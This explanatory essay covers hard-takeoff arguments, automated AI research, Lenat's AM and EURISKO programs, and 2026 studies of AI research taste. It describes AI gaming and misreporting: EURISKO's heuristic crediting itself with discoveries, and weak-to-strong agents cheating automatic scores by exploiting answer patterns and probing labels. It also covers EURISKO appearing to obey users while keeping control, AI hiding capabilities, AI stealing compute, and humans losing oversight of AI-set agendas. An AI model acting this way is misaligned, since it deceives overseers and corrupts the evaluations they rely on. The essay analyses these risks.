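# Hard takeoff and AI systems that choose their own research agenda: what it would mean for the pace of innovation

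## What a hard takeoff is and where the idea came from

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical transition in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or less, because they do the research that improves them. Writers also call it a fast takeoff or, informally, "foom". In a soft takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades, and people see the economy change along the way. Both ideas rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better successors, which then do the same. If this keeps accelerating AI progress, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

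For decades only a few mathematicians, philosophers and bloggers took much interest in the subject. Now companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, are racing to automate AI research, Time reported in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise laboratories to track how much AI already speeds up AI research in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They consider this the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability.

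### Two ways to time a takeoff

People who argue about takeoff speed do not all measure the same thing. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from when a machine reaches human-level intelligence to when it reaches superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is moderate on this scale, but many later writers would call it hard because governments could do little in six months.

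Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), uses economic output instead. His *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles normally falls within a four-year period in which it at least doubles. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) puts the present doubling time of the world economy at about 25 years, or growth of just under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent.

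Elapsed time and Christiano's economic test can classify the same takeoff differently. Suppose that widely used AI doubles world output over four years, and that one system then goes from human level to far beyond it in three months. That takeoff is slow by Christiano's test but hard by elapsed time. Or suppose the same progress takes six years, but regulators keep the systems out of the economy until the end, after which output doubles in a single year. That takeoff is soft by elapsed time but fast by Christiano's test. Even the "slow takeoff" Christiano predicted would be quick in its final stage, because he expected months rather than years to pass between machines that outperform people at everything and runaway growth.

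### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make. Most of the paper presents a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning and memory, because Good thought that designers would first have to understand the brain, or human thought, better.

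The argument has a gap just before the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine might improve on itself only slightly, or take a long time to do it. If the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never pass twenty points, however many redesigns follow. The missing premise is that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, which the philosopher David Chalmers later called the "proportionality thesis".

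Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this premise central to the question. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split further atoms. The reaction grows exponentially if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above one, and dies out if *k* is below one. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of fragments of split atoms. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace of such a process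 therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return per round.

Yudkowsky warned that uranium is not intelligent and that the comparison proves nothing about AI. It does help to sort the possible outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement makes the next one so much harder that the gains peter out. Even a million copies of a brilliant scientist would get little more done than one.
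- In an "intelligence combustion", returns stay slightly above break-even, as they have in the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work.
- In an "intelligence explosion", returns are high and the rounds are short. The AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on other people's servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

The explosion is the hard takeoff. The section "How automated research could speed itself up" uses growth models to examine whether actual returns are high enough to produce one.

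### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the question with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011.

Yudkowsky's case starts from what he called optimization, the ability to find rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection did this blindly and produced brains, which then produced farming, writing and science. Progress accelerated, but none of these inventions redesigned the brain, which is much the same organ that the first farmers had. An AI that can rewrite its own methods would break this pattern. If its programmers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories, it can solve this like any other programming problem, then install the solution in itself and attack the next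 problem with a better memory.

Yudkowsky did not think that every loop of this kind takes off. An optimizing compiler, a program that turns code into faster machine instructions, can process its own code, but it gets only one boost in speed. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, improved for a few rounds and then stalled. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving system should either stall or race ahead. It would improve at a pace people could comfortably follow only if returns diminished at almost exactly the right rate. He cited human evolution as evidence that returns do not collapse. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains had apparently not become drastically harder to find, at least up to the human level. He admitted that this is a great oversimplification. The evidence also comes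 from natural selection, which searches blindly, and engineers who pick the easy improvements first might see quite different returns.

Hanson replied by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to secretly improve a set of tools by using them on one another until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It was years ahead in perhaps the most powerful technology of the century. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered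 that Engelbart's loop was too weak to count, because the tools did not improve the minds of the people using them.

Hanson also read history differently. He counted three great jumps in the growth rate, with the first humans, with farming and with industry. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking land and half through neighbours copying them. Edinburgh and northern Europe gained from starting the industrial revolution, but they needed trading partners and others could imitate them. Being first was worth less as information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky's account seemed to require the jumps to line up with improvements in thinking, and they did not. Few early farmers could write, and Hanson doubted that scientific thinking by itself set off industry. He added that an AI could have full power to change its own design and still lack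 the wisdom to change it usefully.

The dispute rests on a disagreement about what intelligence is made of. Hanson sees it as a large collection of separate skills, each of which takes work. In an interview with AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, he doubted that programmers could yet match even an insect, because an insect handles so many small, messy problems robustly. He rejects the idea of a local explosion, in which a small team "finds and then applies a big innovation in AI software architecture" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). In 2011 Yudkowsky happily borrowed someone else's description of that scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement".

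Hanson also expects major change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by one of his critics, quotes his later forecast that some time in the next few centuries the economy will go through a transition of about a decade and may then double every few months or faster. In the live debate he granted that Yudkowsky had a small chance of being right and that somebody should work on the problem. The two men disagree mostly about whether one project could advance faster than everyone else combined.

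Neither picture has fully matched later events. The strongest AI systems come from companies with enormous data centres rather than from a basement, and they depend on a great many refinements, as Hanson would expect. But one general training method has produced systems that write code, translate and do mathematics without a separate module for each, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better. The 2008 arguments do not settle the separate question of how quickly such systems would improve once they do the research themselves.

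### Does mild acceleration have to come first?

Christiano (2018) makes a simpler argument for the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds*. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extraordinarily capable AI would still transform the world. Similarly, before any AI is great at improving AI, some AI will be mediocre at it and will speed up research and growth, so the world will already be moving fast when the great one arrives.

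Yudkowsky's reply, which Alexander summarises from several long exchanges in 2021, starts with the economic test. Regulators can hold back a useful product for years, so growth figures may not reflect what AI can already do. Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that self-driving cars may still not be on sale to ordinary buyers when AI ends the world. A capable system might also hide its abilities until it no longer has to. In either case, outside observers would see little of what AI can do until much of it appeared at once.

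He also doubts the premise, because some inventions have no useful weaker version. The first atomic bomb had no slightly worse predecessor, and the Wright brothers did not succeed by enlarging an earlier aeroplane that nearly flew. His favourite example is the human brain. The number of neurons grew roughly fourfold from monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase changed the world much, leading to language, mathematics and spacecraft.

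Christiano answers that chimpanzees gained little from a talent for technology, so evolution did not select for the simple changes that would have given them one. When selection finally favoured such changes, the gains came quickly. AI companies look for anything that makes their products more useful, so they would not leave an easy tenfold improvement unused for years. Yudkowsky concedes part of this but points out that evolution selected human brains for chipping flint and outwitting neighbours, and the same brains turned out to be able to build nuclear plants. General ability can reach much further than the tasks that produced it. Alexander came to think that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight, and this seems right, since so much in it depends on what evolution happened to select for. Other precedents support both sides. Chess programs improved steadily, while AlphaGo, which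 plays the board game Go, jumped well past earlier programs.

Christiano's premise is the more plausible of the two for research, where half-useful assistants normally come before excellent ones. His test is weaker, because a four-year doubling of world output requires growth of about 19 percent a year, far above the current rate, and takes four years to complete. If far-superhuman AI came soon, the takeoff could therefore count as fast even though mediocre research systems had been speeding up laboratories for years beforehand. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Detecting early acceleration means looking inside the laboratories, which requires some knowledge of the work done there.

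### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists of a fairly short program and a huge set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model does well at its tasks.

1. Researchers propose an idea, such as a change to the model's structure, its data or the way training rewards good answers.
2. They write the code, increasingly with AI doing the writing.
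3. They test the idea on small models, because a full training run costs far too much to spend on every proposal. They train one model with the change and one without, compare the two, and repeat the test at larger sizes to see whether the gain lasts.
4. They combine the ideas that survive and train the full model, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Further training on worked examples and graded tasks makes it useful as an assistant, or as an agent that carries out long tasks.
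5. They test the result, and what they learn suggests new ideas.

A modern AI system would improve itself differently from the one Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, which edited its own source code in memory. Most of a modern model's ability is in its parameters, and nobody yet knows how to improve these reliably by hand. For such a system, self-improvement mainly means researching how to build a better successor, so each round includes experiments and training runs as well as thought.

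Progress has two sources, computing power and software efficiency. Software efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing. If a new training method reaches the same test score with half the computing, efficiency has doubled. The two roughly multiply, so a laboratory with four times the chips and three times the efficiency can do what would have taken twelve times the chips with the old methods.

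Computing power and software grow at different speeds and from different inputs. More computing power requires chip factories, data centres and electricity, which take years to build. Better software requires research, and a laboratory can use the result at once on machines it already owns. In the comparison with Fermi's pile, software corresponds to the immediate neutrons and chip factories to the late ones. A takeoff that lasts only months would have to come mostly from software, plus whatever hardware the developer could rent, seize or reassign from other jobs. But software research also needs hardware. The small-scale tests in step 3 run on research compute, the computing power that a laboratory sets aside for experiments, and an AI that thinks of a thousand ideas in an afternoon still needs to run those tests to find out which ideas work.

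### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer engineering shows how much such a holdup costs. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a machine speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share, so the remainder limits the whole. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes to the part being sped up, and *s* the factor by which that part gets faster. The speed-up of the whole, *S*, is then

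*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*) and can go no higher.

A ten-month research project might involve six months of thinking, coding and reading results, and four months of waiting for experiments and training runs. An AI that worked ten times faster would finish the six months' work in 0.6 months, so the project would take 4.6 months, a speed-up of about 2.2. If the AI did that work instantly, the four months of waiting would remain, and the speed-up would be 2.5.

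| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A hard takeoff that fit ten years of progress into six months would require research to run twenty times faster. Even if everything else took no time at all, the steps still done at their old speed could account for no more than 5 percent of the original time. Believers in a soft takeoff often use this kind of arithmetic, but it assumes that research is still done the same way. If thinking became much faster and experiments stayed slow, a laboratory would have good reason to run fewer experiments and choose them more carefully. The time saved would depend on how well the AI chose them.

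## What it means for AI systems to choose their own research agenda

Setting a research agenda means choosing which problems to work on, in what order, and with how much of the available resources. In most laboratories, several people share these decisions. A junior researcher decides which test to run tomorrow, a team leader decides which project to drop, and the head of research decides how many chips each team gets. AI systems could take over some of these decisions while people keep the others.

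### The ladder of delegation

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how the company's employees get more open-ended work as they gain experience, and they judge its model Claude by the same ladder:

1. Carry out a specified task. A colleague reports that the export button does not work and asks for a fix.
2. Choose the method for a given goal. A colleague wants to know why the network slows down under heavy load and leaves the employee to work out how to investigate.
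3. Choose the goal. The employee decides what the team should build next quarter.

By May 2026, Claude could usually find its own method when people gave it an engineering goal, but Favaro and Clark still saw large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

Choosing goals in AI research involves decisions of very different sizes. The smallest is which experiment to run next. If a new mix of training data improves a small model's mathematics but harms its writing, somebody has to decide whether to adjust the mix or repeat the test on a larger model. A project decision is whether the team should spend the next three months on training data at all. A programme decision covers the laboratory's whole set of projects and what would count as a better model. Finally, somebody has to divide up the computing power, because projects can't run without it.

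Yudkowsky's version of hard takeoff needs an AI that controls this last decision. He assumes a roughly rational agent that compares many routes to improvement, buys resources where they are cheapest and invests where it expects the highest returns. An AI that only picks the next experiment cannot allocate resources this way.

The decisions in a research agenda can be split between people and AI systems, as they were in a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and a team of Claude agents devised every experiment. The problem was an open one in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents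 closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

### Approval without understanding

A research director can keep the right to refuse every proposal and still lose control of the agenda. Suppose an AI system drafts two hundred project proposals a month and recommends ten, and the director reads the summaries and signs all ten. The system's ranking then determines what the laboratory works on. To regain control, the director must be able to tell good proposals from bad ones and have time to evaluate them.

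Staff at Anthropic who work with capable models already come up with far more ideas and tools than the company has time to pursue, and human review of code has become a bottleneck. Clark warns in *Automating AI Research* that AI systems may contribute so much of the research agenda for their own training that people lose any good intuition for what the changes mean. A laboratory could check how far this has gone by adding deliberately weak proposals to those under review and counting how many its reviewers approve. Who outside the laboratory should have a say is a political question, discussed in "Institutions, daily life and who sets the direction".

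### AM, a program that ranked its own tasks

*AM*, Lenat's (1976) doctoral thesis at Stanford, described a working program that chose its own research tasks as it explored elementary mathematics without a fixed goal. The program started with 115 simple concepts, most of them from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It had no concept of number and no way to prove anything.

AM stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots, such as its definition, examples and generalisations, and most slots started out blank. A task was an instruction to fill in or check one slot. AM kept its tasks on a ranked list, which Lenat called the agenda, and repeatedly carried out the one at the top. Every task came with one or more reasons, each with a rating, and a formula turned these into a priority:

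priority = *R* × (0.2*a* + 0.3*f* + 0.5*c*)

Here *a*, *f* and *c* are the worth, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, of the type of action, the slot and the concept. *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared ratings of the reasons, divided by 1,000 and capped at 1. For the task "check examples of primes", Lenat supposed worths of 100, 700 and 800 and four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. *R* is then about 0.65, the expression in brackets equals 630, and the priority is about 408. The priority also determined the task's budget. A task with a priority of 300 might get 20 seconds of processor time and a set amount of memory, so AM allocated its computing power as well as choosing its next experiment.

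AM generated new tasks from the results of old ones. While looking for examples of equal lists, it tried 244 random pairs and found only two that matched. Under one of its heuristics, a test that things rarely pass may be too strict and a looser version might be more interesting, so AM added "generalise list equality" to its agenda with a rating of 363. Loosening equality produced the concept of two lists having the same length, which led to numbers and then to multiplication, divisors and primes. AM also conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in exactly one way, and that even numbers are sums of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

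All this took about an hour of processor time. AM produced some 200 new concepts. Lenat considered about two dozen significant, roughly another hundred worth a look, and the other sixty or seventy "real losers", such as the set of even primes. AM also defined numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, and kept exploring them although Lenat thought them a waste of time. They turned out to follow a regular pattern. Lenat developed the theory by hand, and then learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915.

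Lenat also tested how much the choice of task mattered by making AM choose worse:

| How AM picked its next task | Speed of major discoveries |
|---|---|
| Always the top-rated task | Normal |
| Alternately the top task and a random one | Down by less than half |
| At random from the top 20 | About 3 times slower |
| At random from the whole list, with all concepts rated equal at the start and no task ever dropped | At least 100 times slower |

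Lenat could also make AM two or three times faster by steering it himself, though he admitted that he had the benefit of hindsight. He thought AM was too improvised for the exact figures to mean much, and the last test changed several things at once. Low-rated tasks also got little processor time, which reduced the harm when AM picked one. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that AM gained much more from avoiding hopeless tasks than from finding the best one.

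### Why AM stalled

AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, so the further it moved from sets, the fewer rules it had that fitted its subject. By the time it reached numbers, it was relying on general rules meant for any kind of object. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown also concluded that AM could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who rebuilt parts of the program, found a further cause. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argued that discovery keeps going only if a program can use its new concepts as raw material for the next ones. The step that led AM to numbers did not meet this condition. It replaced every element of a list with the same token, so a list of five things became five identical marks. This left no structure for the same procedure to work on, and AM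 used that procedure only once. Lenat then named the collection of marks "Numbers", and Haase held that the name supplied a meaning the program had not represented.

Other critics objected that people could learn little from AM's performance. "AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology" (Ritchie and Hanna, 1984) found the program's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive results. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to explain why it worked or why it stopped.

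By 1983 Lenat himself thought that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, because of how he had built the program. He had written AM in LISP, a programming language whose operations are close to those of mathematics, so small random changes to LISP code often produced a sensible mathematical idea. AM had also started with the concept of a bag, a set that allows repeats, which is a natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic. AM did choose its own tasks, but many of the tasks within easy reach were good ones.

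### EURISKO and its revised rules

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a successor to AM, meant to fix that program's shortage of heuristics. EURISKO stored heuristics the same way as other concepts, so heuristics could revise one another. It chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and might work on it for days. It then chose a task within the topic and a rule to apply to the task. A user's request only added a high-priority task to the list, and the program always kept control. For users who disliked this, such as mathematicians, it was made to look as if it obeyed.

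EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat assigned the program this topic and typed in 146 concepts to describe the rules. EURISKO then used about 1,300 hours of processor time to design fleets, simulate battles and learn from the results. Most human entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

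Lenat credited the victory about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to the program. Every morning he reviewed the program's overnight work, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game rather than principles of naval design. One rule cut a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so the program designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

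EURISKO's results in other fields were mixed. In chip design, it found a compact three-dimensional component that performed two logical operations at once. In mathematics, it examined about a thousand new concepts over 500 hours but failed to find the powerful heuristics for set theory and number theory that it was meant to supply. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found what there was to find, or that he had organised the program's knowledge too rigidly.

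EURISKO did worse when it changed its own machinery, introducing bugs whenever it altered the code that controlled its choices. One of its new heuristics quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually found that it did this by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could modify all of the program's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat put a small part of the code where they could not change it. In 1984 he turned to Cyc, a decades-long project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

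### Does a hard takeoff need AI to set the agenda?

AM and EURISKO chose their own tasks and still eventually stalled, so self-direction is not enough for a takeoff. It may not be necessary either. Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research taste, the skill of judging which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. People would set the direction, which is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and Claude would do the rest.

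Under Amdahl's law, if direction-setting is 5 percent of the work and stays at human speed while everything else runs ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up by 1/(0.05 + 0.95/10), or about 6.9 times. Even if everything else took no time at all, the speedup would be 20 times, just enough to fit ten years of progress into six months.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share, with a ceiling of 100 times at 1 percent and about 11 times at 9 percent. Anthropic offers no measurement that would narrow the range. The calculation also assumes that the machines are idle while people think. If a laboratory ran many projects in parallel, its staff could judge one while agents worked on the others, and speeding up the rest of the work tenfold could make research as a whole nearly ten times faster. The ceiling of 20 times would remain, because researchers who once spent 5 percent of their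 week on direction can at most spend all of it that way. More staff, or AI advice that speeds up their decisions, would raise that ceiling, while a large volume of results that each take longer to judge would lower it.

Hours are a poor measure of importance, though. The work that people still do may matter most, an objection that Anthropic itself calls natural. A laboratory that ran ten times as many experiments, each a fifth as informative, would only double its progress. Poorly chosen experiments also waste computing power, even when they take no human time.

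Clark answers that AI research resembles building with Lego more than discovering relativity. Field-changing ideas like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a working system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Much other research varies the settings of known experiments, and a program can pick those settings. In May 2026 Clark did not think that AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but he expected that even uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly. Anthropic makes the same case, with the same Thomas Edison quotation about inspiration and perspiration. Clark wrote the essay alone and Anthropic's piece with Favaro, so the two amount to one argument, in which Anthropic has a stake.

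The argument convincingly shows that AI can do without genius, but not that it can do without taste. Somebody still has to notice which fix is worth trying and when an approach has failed. AM's results fit this reading, since choosing carelessly among good candidates slowed it by a factor of three, and choosing with no filter slowed it by a factor of a hundred or more. Incremental improvements could also stop being enough. Anthropic grants that further progress might need a replacement for the transformer, in which case the pace would depend on rare ideas.

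A laboratory picks its next experiment thousands of times a year but changes its programme only occasionally. If people had to make all the small choices, they would delay the research, but making a few large ones would take little time. A hard takeoff therefore probably requires AI to choose experiments and most projects competently, while people could still set the overall programme. The section "How well AI systems judge which research is worth doing" covers tests of whether AI can make those smaller choices well enough.

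### Whose choice is it?

It is also unclear whether such a system chooses anything. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Much recent progress in code and mathematics comes from a training method in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. People chose the problems and how to check the answers. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgement. That signal has to come from somewhere, and it has to be changed when it stops being useful.

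On this view, the "self" in Anthropic's safety experiment included both the agents and the people who picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Without those people, the agents would have had nothing to improve towards.

Salvaggio adds that a closed loop tends to narrow the range of work. Agents that are copies of one model share the same training, so they drift towards the same tasks, much as a microphone next to its own loudspeaker turns any sound into a howl. Similarly, after AM rated the operation "compose" as interesting, it composed "compose" with itself, then composed the result with itself, and so on. Lenat had to write a heuristic against such repetition, which stopped most of it. A laboratory could vary its agents by training them differently, and Salvaggio accepts that the problem is not impossible to solve.

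In a practical sense, an AI system chooses its research agenda to the extent that its ranking determines which work goes ahead and nobody overrules it. This can be true even if the scores behind the ranking come from people. Scientists get their taste from teachers, examiners and reviewers, and people still say that scientists choose their problems. AM chose its individual tasks in this sense, although Lenat had written every formula behind the ranking.

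A system has more independence if it can also change the scores, as it could in a modern laboratory if AI wrote the tests used to decide whether its successor is an improvement. People would then no longer set the signal that guides the loop, which would remove one of Salvaggio's limits. This arrangement would also recreate the problem of the heuristic that put its name on other rules' discoveries, because changing the scorekeeping can be easier than doing better research. Lenat responded by putting some of the code out of the program's reach. A laboratory could do the same with its final tests, as long as its staff still understood what the tests measured.

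## How well AI systems judge which research is worth doing

If a hard takeoff needs AI that competently chooses experiments and most projects, it matters how well current systems do this. Most tests of this skill, called research taste, date from 2026, and they measure different parts of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates picking interesting problems from designing experiments and interpreting results, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

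### Picking the next step

Anthropic tested the smallest of these choices, what to do next in a research session, on records of its own researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. The researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored low on a test. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher's next step sent the session off course for a while. It showed various Claude models the record up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the AI's step or the researcher's was better. It rated the AI's step better 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026.

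Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so the models only had to improve on known mistakes. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The results therefore do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

The two results together give a rough estimate of Mythos Preview's overall win rate. Suppose that a share *q* of a researcher's decisions resemble the detours, that the rest resemble the strong moves, and that the 20 percent applies to Mythos Preview. Its overall win rate is then 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*). This exceeds one half, which would make the model the better guide, only if the researcher goes astray in more than about 68 percent of decisions.

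Another weakness is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to compare a step with a known outcome to one whose outcome it could only predict. Anthropic ran the second test to check whether the judge simply favoured Claude's answers, and the low win rate suggests that it did not. Hindsight could still have affected both results, by making almost any alternative look better when the original step had failed and making the original step look better when it had worked.

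The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments and graded by the same kind of judge. With only 129 cases, though, chance could move each figure by about eight points either way.

### A whole project with a fixed score

Anthropic's weak-supervision project tested a much longer chain of decisions. A small model labels some training data, making many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. This problem stands in for supervising AI systems smarter than people. Claude agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the small model's performance and what the larger model could reach with correct labels, while two people closed 23 percent. If the small model got 60 percent of answers right and the larger one could reach 80 percent, for example, the people's result would be just under 65 percent and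 the agents' just over 79 percent.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods. The nine agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for five days, started with an advantage because they had the code for the earlier methods, and a chart in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* shows them beginning from the human result. They also worked far more hours than two people can in a week, although the ability to run that many hours at $22 an hour is part of their appeal.

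People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and also gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers. They improved more slowly than agents with assigned directions and finished with a lower score.

In preliminary runs, the agents did much worse when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The ideas were again similar to one another, and many that sounded principled did not work. The agents did best when they could run a small test of an idea, look at the result and change course.

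Wen and colleagues therefore question whether such work needs taste. They suggest that a varied set of attempts might do just as well if only the final result counts. That is plausible for this problem, where each training run took less than two hours and a program graded the answers. It is much less plausible for a decision that ties up thousands of chips for a month, because the laboratory cannot try twenty alternatives and keep the best.

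Agents can also cheat to raise an automatic score. On a set of mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so it could get good marks without using the small model's labels. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also found the answer to a single test question by submitting both possible labels and seeing which one raised the score. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

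For this reason the best evidence comes from data the agents had not worked on. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026). The coding score was still twice the human result, but a second method that Wen and colleagues tried failed on coding. They also adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's own training systems, and got an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted it badly, and they also think the agents' methods tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models on which the agents found them.

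### Designing experiments against human experts

The weak-supervision project's result depended on both good research choices and fast coding, so it does not show how much taste contributed. *TasteVal* separates the two by having the model being tested describe experiments in words, while a second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports back. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. The tasks resemble the work of a frontier laboratory on a small scale, such as choosing training data for a language model.

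Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding assistant, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They express taste as a multiplier on computing power. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. A laboratory using that model could get the same experimental results in half the time.

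Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, had the highest multiplier at 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

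A second measure, the quality of the final result regardless of how long it took, shows no sign of a recent acceleration. It has doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. Newer models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the best result they can reach in 40 hours has kept improving at the old pace. Both measures matter for a hard takeoff, because saving experiment time eases one of the tightest limits on research, but the benefit runs out if models keep reaching much the same results, only faster.

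Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI to sort 540 of the models' submitted solutions by originality into four classes, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a new component. None of the solutions counted as an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts did not invent anything either. About 72 percent of their solutions combined known parts, 20 percent tuned a known recipe and 8 percent changed a part substantially. The tasks evidently reward skilful recombination, as most AI research may too, but they cannot show what happens when recombination is no longer enough.

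The models were weaker at interpreting results. The people with the strongest runs first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake random variation for a real improvement.

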